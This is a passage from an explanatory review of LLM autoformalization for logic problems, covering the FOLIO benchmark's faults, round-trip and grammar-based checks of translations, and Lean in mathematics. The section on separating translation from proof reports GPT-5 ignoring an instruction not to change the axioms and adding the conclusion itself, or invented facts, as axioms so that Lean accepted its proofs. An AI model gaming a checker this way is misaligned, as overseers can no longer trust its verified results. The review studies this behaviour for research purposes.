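An extra premise only rules situations out, so it can turn an undetermined claim into an entailed one but never the reverse. Fabricated premises therefore lead to hallucinated inferences, and missing premises lead to missed conclusions. The taxonomy lists a dropped condition as an omission, but it behaves like a fabrication because "everyone is an employee" asserts more than the original sentence.

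### Do models cheat when they write the axioms?

Kim and colleagues studied whether models exploit their control over the translation. They tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, a set of yes-or-no logic questions. The models wrote the premises as axioms in Lean and tried to prove the conclusion or its negation. Lean checks every step of a proof but accepts any axiom, so a model could "prove" a claim by adding it to the axioms.

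In the baseline test, the models wrote the axioms and proof together and could answer True, False or Uncertain. Their True and False answers were correct 94% to 98% of the time. Most of their other errors were overly cautious answers of Uncertain. On Multi-LogiEval, GPT-5 answered Uncertain to 26.5% of the questions, although that was never the correct answer.

The group then pressured the models by telling them which answer to prove, running each problem once for True and once for False, but let them report failure. In another version, it also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough and left out the worked example of an admitted failure. The models still mostly reported failure when they couldn't find a proof. On FOLIO, at most 11 of the 203 problems got proofs of both True and False, and at most four remained after the group excluded problems with faulty premises or labels.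 Kim and colleagues conclude that systematic cheating did not occur in these conditions.

That seems right for blatant cheating, but the evidence about subtler errors is weak because the judge was a language model, Claude Opus 4.5. It rated the formalization faithful in 95 of the 124 wrong definite answers in these conditions. But if the formalization is faithful and Lean accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the premises, so each of the 95 must involve a wrong label, an ambiguous question, an answer that doesn't match the proof, or a mistranslation that the judge missed.

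The judge missed some errors. In one FOLIO problem, it did not flag that DeepSeek-R1 had translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. When the group checked 50 of the judge's decisions by hand, it found six missed errors and some false alarms.

### Separating translation from proof

As a safeguard, Kim and colleagues also tried keeping the axioms fixed while the model wrote the proof. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem. It then received them along with the original text and had to supply the proof without changing anything.

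The two-step method did worse than the baseline. In 207 attempts (three runs of FOLIO's 69 undetermined problems), GPT-5 gave a definite answer with an accepted proof 13 times at baseline and 90 times with the two-step method. For DeepSeek-R1, the number rose from 12 to 55. The separation may not be the only cause, since the baseline prompt had a worked example of an Uncertain answer and the second-step prompt's only example was a successful proof.

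GPT-5 often ignored the instruction to leave the axioms alone. It added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. The judge classified 105 of these cases:

- In 59, GPT-5 had added the conclusion itself.
- In 17, it had added common knowledge that the premises don't contain.
- In 13, it had invented something with no basis in the text or in common knowledge.
- In 12, the new axioms created a contradiction.
- Two contained mistranslations, and two were faithful.

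The added axioms tended to appear after failed attempts at a proof. A program can easily find them by comparing the original axioms with the final ones. GPT-5 didn't always rely on the additions, and sometimes answered Uncertain after "proving" the claim.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms in the second step. Its errors were already in the translation. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most in the last summer Olympics. Strictly, this needs a bridging assumption that whoever wins the most medals in the host city wins the most at those Games. GPT-5 represented the place and the event separately, couldn't find a proof, added the conclusion as an axiom and answered Uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning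 trace contains a remark that this reading would make the theorem trivial.

DeepSeek-R1's answer, True, matched the label, and the judge flagged no error. Most readers would also accept the inference. But the proof doesn't state the assumption it relies on, so nobody reviewing it would know they were accepting one. The study can't show how often this happens because it would have to count such cases with the same judge that misses them.

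### Faults in the test problems

The two-directional test also exposed faults in FOLIO. Seven problems have contradictory premises, so no label can be right for them. In four of them, one premise is that James works in the lab and another is that he neither works in the lab nor has a part-time job. In the other three, Hannah has a student job, everyone with a student job needs to earn money, and if Hannah needs to earn money then she doesn't need to.

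Kim and colleagues also found one conclusion labeled Uncertain that they think should be labeled False. The conclusion is that Beijing is in southern China, but the premises place it in northern China. By strict logic, the conclusion is False only if the premises also rule out a city being in both, just as the office example needs the premise that no employee is a contractor.

Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) found many more faults in a more thorough audit, *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*. They reviewed 275 FOLIO entries by hand, made up of 73 stories of about six sentences each and 202 single conclusions. The official formulas were wrong in 42.5% of the entries. They also corrected 17 of the 202 labels (8.4%). Earlier, *LINC* (2023) had removed only 22 of 204 examples, mostly for faults that a program can detect, such as unbalanced parentheses or a missing formula.

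These errors may affect some of the results described earlier. Huang and colleagues, and Mohammad and Hasan, each used 204 FOLIO examples, the same number as in the original validation set. If the labels had similar faults, a few percentage points of the models' apparent error rate may come from errors in the answer key.

Automatic repair can make this worse. *Agentified Assessment* describes a procedure in which language models revise the formulas until the solver's verdict matches the expected label. This may fix a bad translation when the label is right, but when the label is wrong, it favors a mistranslation that produces the wrong verdict.

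### How accurate the translations are

Brunello and colleagues tested three models on FOLIO, first against the original formulas and then against their corrected versions. They gave each model the predicates and names to use, which makes the task easier than starting from plain text.

| Model | Accuracy against original formulas | Accuracy against corrected formulas | Corrected, unambiguous entries only |
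|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 69.0% |

Much of the models' apparent weakness was therefore the fault of the dataset. Some of the rest comes from sentences with more than one fair reading. "Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds" may or may not allow a pet to be both, and the reference formula can follow only one reading. (In the office, both readings of "or" give the same verdicts, because the second premise already rules out being both an employee and a contractor.)

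Results on single sentences look better. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) found that models such as o3-mini do well on them, and Brunello and colleagues put the accuracy at about 80%. But a solver needs a correct translation of every premise. If errors are independent, a model that translates 80% of sentences correctly gets a whole six-sentence story right only 26% of the time. At 95% per sentence, the figure is 74%.

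Reasoning steps are about as hard to translate. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, had GPT-4.1 translate its own arguments about computer programs. They checked the translations of 108 steps by hand and found 90 (83.3%) correct. Some of the faulty translations left out a condition that the argument had established earlier, so a sound step looked invalid. Others turned the program instruction x = x + 1, which raises x by one, into an equation that no number satisfies, so any conclusion passes if that equation is among the step's conditions.

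Translation errors do limited damage in this system because the audit only gives the model feedback, and a separate tool checks the final result against the program itself. A bad translation can waste time, but it can't get a wrong result accepted. A checker for contracts or company rules has no second test, because its solver works only from the translated text.

### Translating back and forth

A round trip is one way to look for errors without a correct formula to compare against. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) have a model translate a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. Z3 then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tried this on 227 traffic and wildlife rules from Texas, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

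A round-trip check compares the formula a model first writes for a rule with the one it gets by translating that formula into English and back. The two formulas can agree and still be wrong, because neither is compared with the original rule. Suppose the first formula reverses "every auditor is an employee". A competent model will translate the formula as "every employee is an auditor" and then translate that sentence into the same formula, so the check passes despite the error. A correct first formula can also fail the check if the model mistranslates it into English.

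Amrollahi and colleagues report that the rules that failed the comparison showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as those that passed. However, they measured drift by comparing the original rule with the English back-translation. A mistake in the back-translation alone would both increase the drift and make the formulas disagree, so this result is weak evidence about the first formula. Their repair procedure is more useful here because a model compares the first formula with the rule, but only after the round trip has failed.

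*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) tested round trips by making one small change to each of thousands of correct formulas. On ProofWriter sentences, a round trip with the small model Qwen2.5-7B accepted 90.3% of the correct formulas but rejected only 22.0% of the altered ones. On a new set with longer sentences, a vote of three small models rejected nearly everything, including 99.1% of the correct formulas.

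### Other ways to check a translation

Clark and Katz propose comparing the model's formula with the possible readings of the sentence, which their system works out using a hand-built grammar of English. "Every student read a book", for instance, may mean that all the students read the same book or that each read some book, not necessarily the same one. A fixed program turns the readings into formulas, and Z3 tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. If the system can't analyse the sentence fully, it abstains.

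Clark and Katz's system accepted all 1,000 correct formulas and rejected all 1,000 altered ones on the set with longer sentences. When asked to judge the formulas directly, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 98.8% of the correct ones but also half of the altered ones. The system's perfect scores on ProofWriter are weaker evidence, because Clark and Katz built that test from formulas it had already accepted. It accepted 77.8% of all the correct ProofWriter formulas and abstained on the rest.

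The more premises a problem has, the more likely the system is to abstain on at least one. With small models as translators, it certified every premise and the question for only 25.5% of ProofWriter problems, though all the resulting answers were correct. Contracts would be much harder than the simple test sentences, and even those needed separate settings for each dataset.

The grammar can allow a reading that nobody intends. The system accepted "no A is P" as a translation of sentences like "some A is not P". For example, it would accept "no auditor is on the night list" as a translation of "some auditor is not on the night list".

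Quan and colleagues prompt a language model to check the quantifiers in the formulas (words such as "all" and "some") against general knowledge about the world. The check is meant to correct axioms such as "all animals are mammals". When they removed it, human reviewers found more quantifier errors, but the number of successful proofs changed little. A high rate of successful proofs is therefore not evidence that the translation is faithful.

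A check that lets a model correct premises suits science explanations, which are supposed to be true. It would be dangerous in a test of logic, where a reasoner must accept the premises whether or not they are true. The model might "correct" the premise "all mammals walk" and so introduce belief bias.

Brunello and colleagues use a model to decide what people should review first. Gemma 4 judged each FOLIO formula and rewrote those it rejected or was unsure about. It approved about half of the formulas, and over 97% of those were correct. In a simulation with a reviewer who never makes mistakes, 90% of the entries were correct after the reviewer had checked about 20% of them, compared with 76% when the reviewer checked the original formulas in random order. This seems the most practical of these methods for large collections, although the model's approval would need retesting on any new kind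 of text.

### When the solver runs out of time

Even with a perfect translation, a solver may fail to return an answer because, as mentioned earlier, no program can decide every question of entailment in first-order logic. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved this in 1936. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if the premises entail the claim, but it may run forever if they don't, and there is no general way to tell whether a search still running will ever find one.

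A claim is undetermined if the premises fit both a situation where it is true and one where it is false. A timeout doesn't show that both exist. Such situations can be hard to find because some premises fit only infinite ones. Suppose an office has at least one employee, and for every employee there is a more senior employee. Suppose also that nobody is senior to themselves, and anyone senior to your senior is senior to you. These premises are consistent, but only an office with infinitely many employees satisfies them. A program that tried ever larger finite offices would never finish.

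The problem of Dana and Eli is much easier. It has four properties (auditor, employee, contractor and on the night list), so there are only 2⁴ = 16 kinds of people. People of the same kind are interchangeable under these premises. If any situation fits the premises, so does one with at most 16 people, and a solver could settle every claim about these properties by trying all situations up to that size.

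Researchers handle timeouts and failed proofs in different ways. Clark and Katz give Z3 three seconds for each comparison and treat a timeout as inconclusive. *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (2025) counts a formula as correct only if a solver proves that it matches the reference. In the EPFL study, a model answers Uncertain when it has proved neither the claim nor its negation. That answer may be correct, but it rests on a failed search, and Lean has not checked it.

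Timeouts are probably a minor problem for short texts. All of Amrollahi and colleagues' comparisons of Texas rules finished in under a second.

### Why mathematics is easier to check

A mathematician who wants to rely on a Lean proof has to read the formal statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses. Lean checks the rest, however long the proof is. Many of the definitions come from a shared library that other people have already examined. Lean can also list every axiom a proof depends on, which would expose a conclusion added as an axiom. In a logic problem about an office, every premise is an axiom, so the list helps only if somebody compares it with the text of the problem.

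In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, along with a Lean version. OpenAI describes the release in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Experts checking the Lean version can concentrate on whether one fixed statement expresses the conjecture.

Settling the formal statement early also stops a model from changing it to something easier. *Relative formalization in Isabelle/HOL of a result in inverse problems* (2026) had its main theorem translated before the proof was started and then kept the translation unchanged. The proof relies on published results without reproving them, so their translations act as extra axioms. To test these, the paper had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol search for a contradiction for 24 hours, and ran this test twice. Such a search can expose inconsistent axioms,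 but a mistranslated result may be false without contradicting anything else.

Formal statements in mathematics are often wrong too. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, examined miniF2F, a popular benchmark of 488 competition problems in English and Lean. The English and Lean versions of more than half the problems did not match. Many Lean statements were easier than the originals, for instance because they covered only non-negative numbers or included an extra assumption. Sixteen were impossible to prove, some because of a missing bracket or a wrong function.

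Such mismatches can greatly inflate results. With the best pair of translator and prover in the study, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the original test problems. The figure fell to 49.2% when Ospanov and colleagues gave no credit for proofs of greatly simplified versions. Automatic judges didn't reliably catch bad translations. One judge approved about 97% of the statements from a translation model called Herald, while human reviewers approved about 66%.

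Feedback from Lean helps models write statements that Lean accepts, but acceptance is a poor guide to whether a statement keeps its original meaning. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Lean accepted 87.2% of one system's statements, while a language-model judge rated only 57.7% as faithful. According to human labels, real translation errors accounted for 23.8 percentage points of the 29.5-point gap. Lean's feedback improved both figures, but nearly half of the additional statements that Lean accepted were not faithful.

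Companies can copy part of the mathematicians' approach. A leave policy rarely changes, so staff can review its formal rules once and then keep them fixed, much as experts review a theorem. But each customer question and chatbot answer needs a new translation, which normally no one reads before the solver returns a result.
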